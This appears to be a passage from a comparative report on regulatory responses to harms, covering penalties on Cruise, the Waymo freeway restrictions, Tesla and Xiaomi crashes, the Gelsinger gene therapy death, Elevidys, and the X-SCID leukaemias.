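The California Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, fined Cruise $112,500. This was the most the commission could impose, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation (SFist, 2024), so the fullest public account of the briefings is still the one Cruise commissioned.

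NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Cruise and required closer reporting for at least two years. The company had to tell the agency how many cars it was running and how far they drove, summarise software updates that might affect the driving system, and report traffic violations.

In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 criminal fine against Cruise in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if the company cooperated and ran a safety compliance programme.

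This admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier, but that finding was mostly about the spoken briefings. The criminal charge concerned the written report Cruise filed on the afternoon after the crash, which omitted the dragging. Cruise did not correct the omission in a second report ten days after the crash, even though NHTSA already had the video. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders had made a paralegal primarily responsible for these reports, with little supervision from the company's lawyers.

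The three penalties for Cruise's omissions came to about $2.1 million. Cruise paid nearly four times as much, $8 million, to settle the injured woman's private claim.

The larger losses were commercial. Cruise took its autonomous cars off the road nationwide, recalled them to update the software and cut its workforce by 24%. Its chief executive left. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

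GM did not mention the crash as a reason, but it may have contributed, since Cruise had spent more than a year without driverless service in San Francisco while its rivals kept operating. California had written down what Cruise must do to return, which Arizona had not done for Uber. The result was still much the same, because GM gave up before Cruise regained its driverless permits in California.

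### Waymo loses the freeways

Waymo kept its permits throughout Cruise's suspension and became the clearest test of a narrower response. It began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By May 2026, federal records showed that its cars had entered closed freeway construction areas 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In Phoenix, the cars had driven past ramp closure signs.

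Waymo suspended freeway service on 19 May and recalled about 4,000 vehicles. It is not entirely clear how much of this was voluntary. Waymo described the pause as its own decision, but a DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" following incidents on 18 May.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix first, on 29 July. It said only that Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). On 14 August, between the two freeway halts, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) allowed Waymo to expand by approving its passenger safety plan for a larger territory and a new vehicle, both of which the DMV had already approved.

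On 11 November, six days after three Waymo cars entered the construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, the DMV restricted the company's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department did not announce the restrictions until 17 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

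The department acted within a week over Waymo, when nobody had been hurt, but took three weeks over Cruise after a serious injury. This was partly because Waymo had already tried to fix the problem and had evidently failed. The department stressed "recurring incursions" into places where people were working.

A partial restriction is also easier to impose, so officials have less reason to wait for an injury before acting. Suspending Cruise's permits ended its driverless business in the state. Under its freeway restriction, Waymo could still give more than half a million rides a week on surface streets across its markets and test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

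Five of the 13 operating areas had offered driverless freeway rides, and with Waymo's own pause in other states, the rides stopped in all five (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

### Whether the crash figures should have saved Waymo

Waymo's safety record makes the decision look harsh. Besides its lower overall rate of injury crashes, the company reports that, compared with similar human drivers, its cars have 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death and 93% fewer that injure pedestrians. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* includes Waymo's statement in May that its cars drive through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, and thirteen errors are very few by comparison.

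A car with an excellent overall record can still handle one rare situation badly, though, and these averages provide little evidence about the hazard that worried the DMV. The crash figures run to June 2026, but Waymo had offered public freeway rides only since November 2025 and had suspended them for the last six weeks of the period. The daily count does not separate freeway closures from roadworks on city streets.

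Shared software makes that situation more worrying. When one human driver misses a closure sign, it reveals little about the next driver, but three Waymo cars entered the same closure. Construction crews work on foot beside traffic lanes, so a repeated error there could kill someone even if the first dozen errors did no harm. A successful correction can also reach every car. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, told Sataua that constant software changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

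On this evidence, the restriction was reasonable because it was limited to the roads where the errors had happened and followed a failed repair. Its weakness is that the department has not published how many error-free miles or closures it would require to lift the restriction. The department told Cruise in 2023 that there was "no set time for a suspension", and the same seems to be true here.

### A death outside the permit

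Three weeks before the freeway order, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man on Interstate 80 in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. He was apparently trying to cross the freeway on foot at about 2:35 a.m. on 22 October. *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026), published the same day, reported that the driver told police the car was in "Full Self-Driving" mode.

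Highway Patrol officers watched the car's video and determined that the car was travelling at 70 miles per hour and that it braked and steered left before hitting him. At least one other vehicle then struck him and left. The officers did not cite the Tesla's driver at the scene, but said that prosecutors could bring charges if the investigation found the driver responsible.

Despite its name, the Tesla system requires a driver to remain in control at all times. California's driverless permits do not cover it, so the DMV had no such permit to restrict. The first questions were about the person at the wheel, as they had been in Tempe. Waymo's cars have no one at the wheel, so the company has to answer for their mistakes from the start.

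The comparison shows how much the regulatory response depends on a car's legal category. Regulators could move against Waymo without proving that it had hurt anyone, whereas Tesla's system is mainly a matter for NHTSA, which opened an investigation in 2025 after 58 reports of cars ignoring traffic lights or making dangerous turns and lane changes. It would be unfair to conclude that California cares more about a closed lane than a death, because so far only the driver has said that the car was in self-driving mode, and a person crossing a dark freeway might have died whether or not the system was driving.

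### China's response to the Xiaomi deaths

In China, a national ministry could act on driver assistance directly because carmakers need its approval for the models they sell. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Like the Waymo incidents, the crash involved roadworks. Xiaomi said the car's assistance system was driving at 116 kilometres per hour as it approached a closed lane. The system gave a warning and the driver took over, but the car hit a concrete barrier seconds later.

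In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned the country's carmakers. It told them to test assistance systems thoroughly, to be clear about the systems' limits, and to stop exaggerating in advertisements. It also tightened control over the software updates that companies send to cars already on the road. In September it published a draft compulsory safety standard for driver assistance. The same month, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to update their software.

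The ministry thus put new conditions on the whole industry after deaths in one company's car, which neither Arizona nor Florida had done. It still approved two models in December 2025 that could drive themselves in limited conditions, on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

These measures targeted cars sold to consumers. Robotaxis operate under separate permits, issued by cities that compete to host them, so the Xiaomi case is poor evidence of how a Chinese city would treat a robotaxi company it had worked to attract. A national ministry risks less by being strict than a city does, since a carmaker cannot escape the ministry's rules by moving to another province.

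## Enforcing old rules and adding new monitoring: US gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger, aged 18, died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) gave him an experimental gene therapy. A working group at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, presumed in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that his was the first death directly related to gene transfer in ten years of human trials.

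Drug trials had always been more tightly regulated than road testing in Arizona. The FDA had rules for running them and could stop a trial by telephone. A second federal body had also been able to refuse gene therapy trials, but NIH took away that power two years before Gelsinger died.

### How the NIH committee lost its veto

Gene therapy treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, usually using a disabled virus as the carrier, or vector. In the early 1990s most US trials had to satisfy two federal agencies. The FDA reviewed each one as it would any experimental drug. NIH consulted its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists, ethicists and others that discussed proposals in public. The committee's rules applied to researchers at institutions that took NIH money for this kind of work, which included most of the field.

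By 1995 the committee had recommended 113 trials for approval, and the dangers people had initially feared had not appeared. That March it voted to stop reviewing trials that resembled earlier ones. In July 1996 NIH director Harold Varmus proposed abolishing the committee and leaving all approvals to the FDA.

NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) gives the reasons for ending NIH approval of gene therapy trials. The FDA already had legal authority over the trials, so a second approval duplicated its work. People also tended to mistake NIH's safety approval for a scientific endorsement, and some early trials were poorly designed and had too little laboratory work behind them. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely consider moral questions and could ignore a committee with no power of its own.

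The comments NIH received on ending the committee's approvals were almost evenly split, with 23 in favour and 24 against. All eleven comments from industry supported the change, and all six from patient and consumer groups opposed it. Varmus kept the committee, because two-thirds of those who commented on abolishing it opposed the idea, but he cut its membership from 25 to 15 and removed its power to approve trials. BioWorld reported that the members accepted this as a reasonable compromise by 12 votes to none, with two abstentions. NIH predicted no "untoward effects on human health".

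From October 1997 the committee could only discuss trials. It chose about one in ten for a public meeting, and researchers could start treating people before the meeting.

The committee approved Penn's trial in 1995, before this change took away its veto, so the change did not directly cause what happened there. It may have done harm indirectly. NIH's working group thought it had made people less willing to serve on the committee and had given researchers the impression that the committee's recommendations were unimportant. Researchers who believed that would have had little reason to take care over the reports they had to send it.

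### The trial at Penn

Gelsinger, who came from Tucson, had a shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea for the body to excrete. Without enough OTC, ammonia from digested protein builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. The OTC gene is on the X chromosome, and the severe form of the shortage often kills boys soon after birth. Gelsinger's form was mild. He had been in a coma three times, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, but by 1999 a restricted diet and a lot of medicine kept him well.

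The researchers put a working copy of the OTC gene into a disabled form of adenovirus, a kind of virus that can cause colds. The same approach had corrected the disorder in mice. Penn's trial was a phase 1 study, which tests safety and dose rather than whether a treatment works.

The team had planned to treat critically ill newborns, but Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at Penn, advised using fairly healthy adults instead because the parents of a dying baby can hardly consent freely. *Penn Settles Gene Therapy Suit*, a 2000 press report, calls that advice controversial. Fairly healthy adults had far more to lose than dying newborns. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, Gelsinger could expect little benefit and volunteered because the results might help others.

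Doctors infused the virus into the artery that supplies the liver. They treated six groups of three or four people and raised the dose with each group, from 2 × 10⁹ virus particles per kilogram of body weight to 6 × 10¹¹, a 300-fold increase. The safety of this design depends on how the team responds to early warnings, because researchers use the reactions in one group to decide whether to go on to the next. Gelsinger was in the group that received the highest dose.

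Gelsinger's immune system reacted to the virus much more strongly than other volunteers' had. *CRISPR Gene Therapy*, a review article, describes a chain of organ failures that killed him within four days. In earlier experiments, two rhesus monkeys had died from a similar destruction of liver cells.

The treatment also did very little for the disease. It reached about 1% of the volunteers' liver cells, according to *Adenoviral Vectors for Gene Therapy of Hereditary Diseases*.

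### What the inspectors found

FDA inspectors examined the trial between 30 November 1999 and 19 January 2000, according to FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000). Rules already in force covered each of their main findings.

| What the FDA alleged | Rule in force in 1999 |
|---|---|
| The team treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit | Researchers must follow the plan submitted to the FDA |
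| It did not properly report serious side effects in earlier volunteers | The trial plan and federal drug rules both required reports |
| It did not tell volunteers about the monkey deaths | Volunteers must hear about foreseeable risks before they consent |
| It kept inadequate records of how some volunteers had consented | Researchers must document consent |

The unreported side effects may matter most, because the team kept raising the dose. If the team had reported them as the plan required, the FDA would have had a chance to stop the trial before it reached Gelsinger's group.

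The financial interests in the trial were also a problem, but the FDA's rules did not forbid them. James Wilson, who ran Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and sponsored the trial, had founded a company called Genovo, and both he and the university held stakes in it. William Kelley, a former dean of the medical school, held key patents on the technique. Universities managed conflicts of interest themselves. They assured NIH that they had resolved each conflict, but gave details only if NIH asked.

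Penn and the researchers denied wrongdoing. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* quotes their position that their conduct was "at all times lawful and appropriate". The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The FDA had rules against nearly everything it alleged at Penn, whereas Arizona's officials had no rule against most of what Uber did wrong. But FDA inspectors did not arrive at Penn until ten weeks after the death. Until then, the agency had largely depended on researchers to report their own problems.

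### From one trial to the whole field

The FDA put the trial on clinical hold as soon as it heard of the death, then looked for other trials with the same risk. It contacted everyone giving patients adenovirus through a blood vessel, asked whether they had seen clotting or liver problems, and told them to warn volunteers. In October it put two cancer trials on hold because they also delivered high doses of adenovirus to the liver. Trials that used the virus in other ways could continue.

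Arizona had suspended one company but not others that might have had the same weakness. The FDA could be more precise because it had a file on every trial in the country, including the virus, dose and route of delivery used.

In January 2000, after the inspection, the FDA extended the hold to all human trials at Wilson's institute. A spokeswoman for the agency told The Pennsylvania Gazette that the trials could resume once the institute proved it could run them with the "proper amount of oversight". The condition was vague, but nobody had to interpret it because Penn decided in May that the institute would no longer run human trials.

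NIH, meanwhile, had written to about 70 researchers who were using the same or similar methods, and their replies revealed a much wider failure to follow its reporting rules. Those rules already required researchers to report every serious adverse event to NIH immediately. NIH now counted 691 such events in trials with adenovirus, and researchers had reported only 39 of them on time, so the committee responsible for spotting patterns had been working without the data. Many of the volunteers were gravely ill before they enrolled, and most of these events may have had nothing to do with the therapy.

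Some researchers had also marked their reports as confidential. The committee had objected to this at a meeting on 2 and 3 September 1999, two weeks before Gelsinger died, so at least one later reform was not purely a reaction to his death.

The Senate's public health subcommittee held a hearing on 2 February 2000. Its chairman, the Tennessee Republican Bill Frist, spoke of a "multisystem failure", and Gelsinger's father, Paul, testified that he had been "misled", according to California Healthline's *Gene Therapy*. Frist told The Daily Princetonian (2000) that the oversight system was failing patients but that the science should advance.

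The government's main new measure, a monitoring plan for gene therapy trials, followed in March. Sponsors had to tell the FDA how they would supervise each study and who would do it. The FDA would review those arrangements and carry out more inspections, and the two agencies would hold regular meetings where researchers shared safety data.

That same week the NIH committee rejected a petition for a temporary moratorium on all trials with viral vectors. The trade association BIO (2000) had testified against it, as had patients and patient groups. In 1996 patient groups had wanted the stricter review, but a moratorium would have suspended trials that some of their members hoped to join.

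### Review before treatment, but no veto

Officials considered giving the committee its veto back, according to BioCentury's *Dickering over gene therapy* (1999). In July 2000, NIH's working group recommended a weaker rule, under which no volunteer could enter a trial until the committee had finished reviewing it. When the group pressed committee members on whether they wanted the veto, it found they cared mainly about seeing a trial before anyone had received the treatment.

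NIH changed its guidelines accordingly that October. Each research institution's existing biosafety committee could no longer give final approval until the NIH committee had finished its review. Researchers could still reject the NIH committee's advice, but under the working group's plan they would have to explain why in public.

The group could not agree on how to report adverse events. Some members wanted only the FDA to receive reports because sending them to two agencies caused confusion. Most thought NIH should keep receiving them because the law prevented the FDA from publishing much of what companies told it. Three members went further and wanted researchers to report every serious event in real time, whether or not they thought the therapy had caused it. They argued that any error should be "in the direction of protecting patients".

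### Who paid

*Gelsingers, UPenn settle suit* (Fox, 2000) reported that Gelsinger's family sued in September 2000 and settled in early November for an undisclosed sum. At the end of that month, the FDA began proceedings to bar Wilson from testing experimental drugs on people. Jeffrey Kahn, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, called this a "death penalty, of sorts, for researchers" in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (2000). The agency also sent warning letters to Steven Raper of Penn and Mark Batshaw of Children's National Medical Center in Washington, who had both worked on the trial.

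The federal government reached its own settlement more than four years later, in February 2005. Penn agreed to pay $517,496 and Children's National $514,622, and both institutions agreed to change how they protected research volunteers. Wilson had been banned from leading human trials since 2000, and the ban was extended until 2010, according to the British charity Progress Educational Trust. Batshaw and Raper accepted lighter restrictions.

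The settlement resolved allegations of false statements and claims made between July 1998 and September 1999, so the government treated the case as civil fraud. Cruise's penalties in California were also for what the company had reported or left out. A false or missing report is easier to prove than a dangerous decision, and it usually breaks a clear rule.

Just over $1 million was a small sum for two large institutions. The restrictions on the researchers probably did more to deter others, since they kept a leader of the field out of human trials for a decade. They also penalized the people in charge, whereas in Tempe only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

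### What lasted and what lapsed

Before Gelsinger died, the FDA could already order clinical holds and demand prompt reports of unexpected deaths, and it still can. The NIH committee's pre-treatment review was introduced after his death and remained in place for almost nineteen years.

Researchers came to resent the review process. Anyone with NIH funding had to send a thick application to a 21-person panel, which received 50 to 100 proposals a year and discussed about a fifth of them in public, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The National Academies' *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) recommended public review only for exceptional trials and proposed that NIH's director, rather than the panel, choose them.

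NIH narrowed the reviews in 2016. In 2018 the heads of NIH and the FDA wrote in a medical journal that the agencies' overlapping oversight was no longer necessary, Inside Health Policy reported. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials and stopped collecting separate safety reports.

This was essentially Varmus's argument from 1996, and it had become stronger because researchers had since treated many more people and the FDA had approved several gene therapies. A review that suits a field where every trial is novel can become a formality once most trials resemble earlier ones.

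Still, the two agencies had never done quite the same job. The FDA keeps much of what it learns confidential, whereas the committee met in public and could discuss a trial's ethics as well as its safety. When the committee's reviews ended, the FDA continued to scrutinize trials, but most of the public discussion stopped.

### Did the death cost the field a decade?

People in the field often describe Gelsinger's death as the start of a lost decade. *Gene therapy*, a recent review for clinicians, lists the death among several setbacks that slowed development. *Small populations, big impact* argues that reactions to such events can be disproportionate, and that the resulting delays hurt patients with rare diseases who have few other options.

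The number of new gene therapy trials fell but did not collapse. The FDA received 55 new gene therapy applications in the 1999 fiscal year. Worldwide, researchers began roughly a fifth fewer trials in 2000 than in 1999, but the yearly number was back near its earlier level by about 2005.

Funding is harder to interpret because biotechnology shares peaked in March 2000 and then fell steeply with the rest of the technology market. Gene therapy companies would have struggled to raise money in the next few years even if Gelsinger had not died.

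The dates of the first approvals fit the claim better. Europe did not approve a gene therapy until 2012, and the FDA approved its first for an inherited disease in 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death. But the long wait could have had other causes, and there is a good case that the science was not ready in 1999.

In 1995 NIH asked a panel to assess whether gene therapy worked, and the panel found no trial that had clearly shown a benefit to patients. By mid-2000 only three of the hundreds of trials had reached phase 3, the large studies that normally come before approval. In 2009, *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* still reported little progress since the first trial in 1990. Nine of those nineteen years came before Gelsinger's death. French researchers also found that a different type of vector could cause leukaemia, a problem unrelated to what had happened at Penn.

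The treatments that succeeded in 2012 and 2017 used a different carrier, the adeno-associated virus (AAV), which generally provokes a milder immune reaction. Wilson's laboratory, barred from human trials, discovered several useful new types of AAV in the early 2000s, so the death may have hastened the move to a better carrier.

Gelsinger's death probably slowed work with adenovirus in the liver, and it may have delayed new trials in the wider field by a year or two. A ten-year delay is hard to believe. The Penn treatment reached about one liver cell in a hundred, so it was far from a cure when the FDA stopped it.

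### The deaths after Elevidys

AAV had its own dangers. Elevidys, made by the US company Sarepta, is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. A single infusion uses an AAV to deliver a gene for a shortened form of dystrophin, the muscle protein that patients lack. The treatment costs $3.2 million, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

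Elevidys went on sale in 2023. For patients who could no longer walk, it had only accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early signs of benefit while the company gathers proof. *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* (Pharmaceutical Technology) and Pharmacy Times (2025) give most of the dates for later events.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Sarepta announces the death of a patient after Elevidys |
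| June | It announces a second death. Both patients were boys who could not walk, and it stops supplying Elevidys to such patients |
| 17 July | News media reveal the death of a 51-year-old man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy |
| 18 July | The FDA puts Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the man's disease, on hold. It asks the company to stop all Elevidys shipments, and Sarepta refuses |
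| 21 July | Sarepta agrees to pause all US shipments |
| 28 July | The FDA recommends resuming shipments for patients who can walk |
| 14 November | The FDA announces a narrower label |

The FDA asked for a complete halt one day after the third death became public, but four months after the company announced the first. All three patients appeared to have died of acute liver failure after receiving the same type of AAV. As in 1999, the agency acted on a shared vector rather than on one product. BioSpace's *Sarepta Stands Ground Against HHS Request To Stop Elevidys Shipments* reports that the agency also revoked a designation, granted only a month earlier, that was meant to help Sarepta use that vector in further drugs.

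Sarepta could refuse because a clinical hold applies to trials, and Elevidys was already on the market. The FDA can suspend an approved product's licence, but that is a more drastic and formal step, and the agency chose to ask first. It could place a hold on the limb-girdle trials, and did, but this changed little at first. Global Genes reported that Sarepta had paused most of that work two days earlier as part of a restructuring.

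The partial reversal took ten days. The FDA and Brazilian health authorities had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that it was unrelated to Elevidys, according to AABB's *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation* (2025). His death was not among the three that prompted the original request, and none of those three patients was a boy with Duchenne who could still walk. Stopping treatment for that group had been a precaution based on the shared virus. This was sensible for a few days, but there was little evidence for continuing it.

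The November label made the narrower restriction a standing one by removing approval for patients who cannot walk. It also added a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about fatal liver failure. Under the label, patients should have weekly liver tests for at least three months and stay near a suitable hospital for at least two. Sarepta must also follow about 200 patients for a year or more after treatment. BioCentury's *FDA's label changes to Sarepta's Elevidys address physician concerns* (2025) reports that physicians had been raising the concerns behind these changes from the start.

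Sarepta has lost a large part of its market because of the label. Sarepta (2026) reported Elevidys sales of $98.1 million for the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about $205 million a quarter in 2024, and blamed the label for lower sales volumes. Fidler (2026) noted in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that the company had lost most of its market value in the two years to July 2026.

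Patients who cannot walk may regain access. Sarepta is testing whether sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, can protect their livers. It expects to finish enrolling patients by the end of 2026 and to have twelve-week results in early 2027.

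## Pausing a whole field or closing the legal route: gene and cell therapy in Europe and Asia

Jesse Gelsinger could expect little benefit from the treatment that killed him. By contrast, most of the boys who received gene therapy at the Necker hospital in Paris from 1999 gained a working immune system, which they had all lacked. When two of the boys developed leukaemia in 2002, regulators in at least six countries assessed the harm from the same data but disagreed about how much research to stop and for how long.

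### How a successful treatment caused leukaemia

The boys had X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (X-SCID). A fault in one gene leaves the body without a protein that immature cells need to become T cells, which fight infection. Untreated babies rarely live past their first birthday, according to a British health department spokesman quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Gene therapy trials under review following third cancer case*. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease, but not every child has a matched donor.

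Alain Fischer's team in Paris took bone marrow from each boy, isolated the blood-forming stem cells, and exposed them to a disabled mouse leukaemia virus carrying a working copy of the gene. This was a retrovirus, which inserts its genetic material into the chromosomes of the cells it enters, so all the descendants of a corrected cell inherit the new gene. The doctors then returned the cells to the boy, and T cells appeared within two or three months. Nine of the eleven patients gained a working immune system, according to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003).

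The team could not control where the virus inserted the gene. In the first two boys who fell ill, it had landed in or just beside LMO2, a gene that is inactive in mature T cells and can cause leukaemia if turned on. *LMO2 at 25 years* describes how the virus's own genetic switch activated LMO2 from outside the gene's protein-coding region.

Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated that one insertion in 100,000 would fall close enough to LMO2 to activate it. Because each dose contained millions of corrected cells, a boy may have received 500 to 1,000 cells with the inserted gene in that region. Further mutations probably completed the change to cancer. Both boys became ill almost three years after treatment.

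More cases followed. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined* counts six leukaemias among 20 patients, five in Paris and one in a similar trial in London. They appeared 2 to 14 years after treatment, and one was fatal. Eighteen of the 20 patients survived. Reports at the time listed eleven patients in Paris and ten in London, so the later count apparently omits one.

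### What each regulator stopped

Fischer reported the cases quickly. He told the German regulator about the second case on Friday 20 December 2002, and German researchers running similar trials learned of it within a day. The regulators therefore had much the same information when they made different decisions.

| Country | After the first leukaemia | After the second | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|
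| France | Suspended the Paris trial | Kept it suspended | Allowed a restart in May 2004, then suspended the trial again in January 2005 |
| United States | Put three SCID trials on hold | Put 27 more trials on hold, all using retroviruses in blood stem cells | Eased the holds from April 2003 |
| Britain | Let its X-SCID trial continue | Paused it | Let it resume after a review in March 2003 |
| Germany | Kept all 16 retroviral trials on hold, then found that three could continue | Put one of those three back on hold | Decided trial by trial from February 2003 |

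Progress Educational Trust reported that Italy and Japan also suspended their SCID trials and had not lifted the suspensions when the NIH committee backed restarting the American trials in December 2002.

In June 2002, before anyone knew of a human case, Germany's regulator for biological medicines and the German Medical Association recommended halting trials with retroviruses because researchers in Hannover had found leukaemia in mice given modified blood cells. Experts who met that September thought the human risk was low but real, and extended the halt, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Clinical Studies with Retroviral Gene Transfer on Hold* (2002).

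The Germans then sorted the trials by risk. According to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Second Case of Leukaemia after Gene Therapy in France Interferes With Continuation* (2003), a trial for another inherited immune disease went back on hold because, like the Paris trial, it modified blood stem cells. Two trials that modified mature immune cells could probably continue if the researchers told patients about the second leukaemia. Stem cells can produce new blood cells for years, whereas many mature cells die sooner and so have less time to turn cancerous.

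The FDA made a similar distinction, but in two steps. After the first case it stopped only the three American trials that most resembled the French one. An advisory panel recommended letting them proceed with better monitoring and consent forms, and in December the NIH committee agreed. The first boy had a family history of childhood cancer, so he might have been unusually susceptible.

That explanation became much weaker when a second boy fell ill with an insertion near the same gene. In January 2003 the FDA extended the hold to retroviral trials using blood stem cells, whatever the disease. NIH urged researchers to stop enrolling patients in trials that modified blood cells of any kind, because nobody had yet established which type of cell had become cancerous.

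This wider request disrupted research on mature T cells. Carl June, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, stopped an HIV trial that modified such cells, although no leukaemia had appeared in hundreds of patient-years of experience with them. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute said that the institute's review board had put off considering another trial with mature cells. A leukaemia that took three years to appear mattered little to the patients eligible for his melanoma research, half of whom would die within a year.

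NIH's caution was reasonable while the facts were uncertain, and brief. On 10 February, four weeks after the letter, the NIH committee concluded that leukaemia was an inherent risk of the X-SCID treatment rather than a random event. It recommended the treatment only for children who had no suitable donor or whose transplants had failed, but found too little evidence to stop other retroviral trials. Progress Educational Trust reported that the FDA's advisers later voted 19 to 1 to let most of the halted trials proceed, and that the agency eased its restrictions in April.

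### Britain's reasons for carrying on

Britain also paused treatment briefly, though accounts of this episode often treat it as the exception. On 3 October 2002 its Gene Therapy Advisory Committee, which reviewed the ethics of every gene therapy trial in the country, announced a review but did not halt the work at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, according to Clinica's *UK to review gene therapy work amid leukaemia fears* (2002). Maher's *More gene therapy trials halted* reports that when the second French boy fell ill, the London team stopped treating patients while it consulted officials and the families.

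The committee and Britain's drug safety advisers reviewed the evidence together in March 2003 and asked for more research and longer monitoring of patients. But the committee decided it would be "unethical to withdraw its approval", according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*. The hospital could enrol children again, with a separate decision on each one.

The British committee rejected regulators' usual assumption that a pause is the cautious choice, because a baby who could not get a transplant would probably die during the pause. It held that officials had to compare the risk of leukaemia with the risk of leaving the child untreated, and that leukaemia was the smaller danger. Many children with leukaemia also recover after chemotherapy.

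The argument depends on how good the alternatives are. Transplants from half-matched donors, such as parents, had poor results when the Paris trial began but had improved by 2003. Ricardo Sorensen, an American doctor who was following one of the two sick boys, suggested that gene therapy for SCID was no longer justified until researchers understood it better. Harry Malech, who had planned his own X-SCID trial at NIH, said he would wait a year or two whatever the committee advised.

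British and American advisers ended up closer in their positions than their first decisions suggest, since both would accept gene therapy for a child with no good alternative. The practical difference was in timing, as doctors in London had treated five children by the 2003 review and seven by mid-2004, while France was only just preparing to restart.

In December 2007 the committee learned that one of the ten children treated in London had leukaemia. According to BioWorld, the child had received the therapy two years earlier, which was after the committee had allowed the trial to resume. The decision to continue had therefore led to a case of leukaemia, although the child responded well to chemotherapy. The trial's doctors said that all ten children had benefited.

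In its *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2008), the Gene Therapy Advisory Committee still judged the approach the best available treatment for the disease. The trial had closed the year before, so the committee no longer had to decide whether to stop it. Its judgment was fairly convincing for children without a donor, especially as it had predicted the danger and counselled families about it, but would have been much harder to defend for a child who could have had a good transplant.

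### A restart that failed

Fischer planned to restart the French trial with only children older than six months and to limit the number of corrected cells each child received, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Good news for gene therapy*. Both boys with leukaemia had been treated before they were six months old, and a smaller dose would contain fewer dangerous insertions.

In January 2005 France suspended the trial again because a third boy had developed leukaemia symptoms. He had received the therapy at eight months old, so the new age limit would not have excluded him. One of the first two boys had died by then.

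The FDA again told American researchers to stop similar trials. In March its advisers recommended keeping two X-SCID trials suspended but continuing one for ADA-SCID, a related disease, according to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption of One of Three Suspended Gene Therapy*. Retroviruses had inserted themselves near the same cancer genes in ADA-SCID patients, but none had developed leukaemia. The advisers were right that the risk was lower in ADA-SCID, but years later *A case of T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia in retroviral gene therapy* described an ADA-SCID patient who had developed leukaemia.

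A better vector eventually reduced the risk of leukaemia more than the age limit could. Researchers removed the viral switch that had activated neighbouring genes, and *IL2RG-related immunodeficiencies* says the leukaemias spurred this work. The British committee was already reviewing an X-SCID trial with such a vector in 2007, the year the London child fell ill.

### Clinics that charged for unproven cells

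The Paris team worked within a trial, kept samples and shared its data. Private clinics have sold cell treatments without doing any of this, often under legal exceptions meant for other purposes.

The XCell-Center in Düsseldorf injected patients with stem cells from their own bone marrow to treat neurological disorders, with no good evidence that this worked. A ten-year-old boy suffered severe bleeding after an injection into his brain, and in 2010 an 18-month-old child died after a similar procedure.

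Germany began requiring licences for experimental cell therapies in 2009, to comply with new European law, but the XCell-Center stayed open because existing providers had 18 months to adjust (Poulos, 2018, *The limited application of stem cells in medicine*). The clinic closed in 2011.

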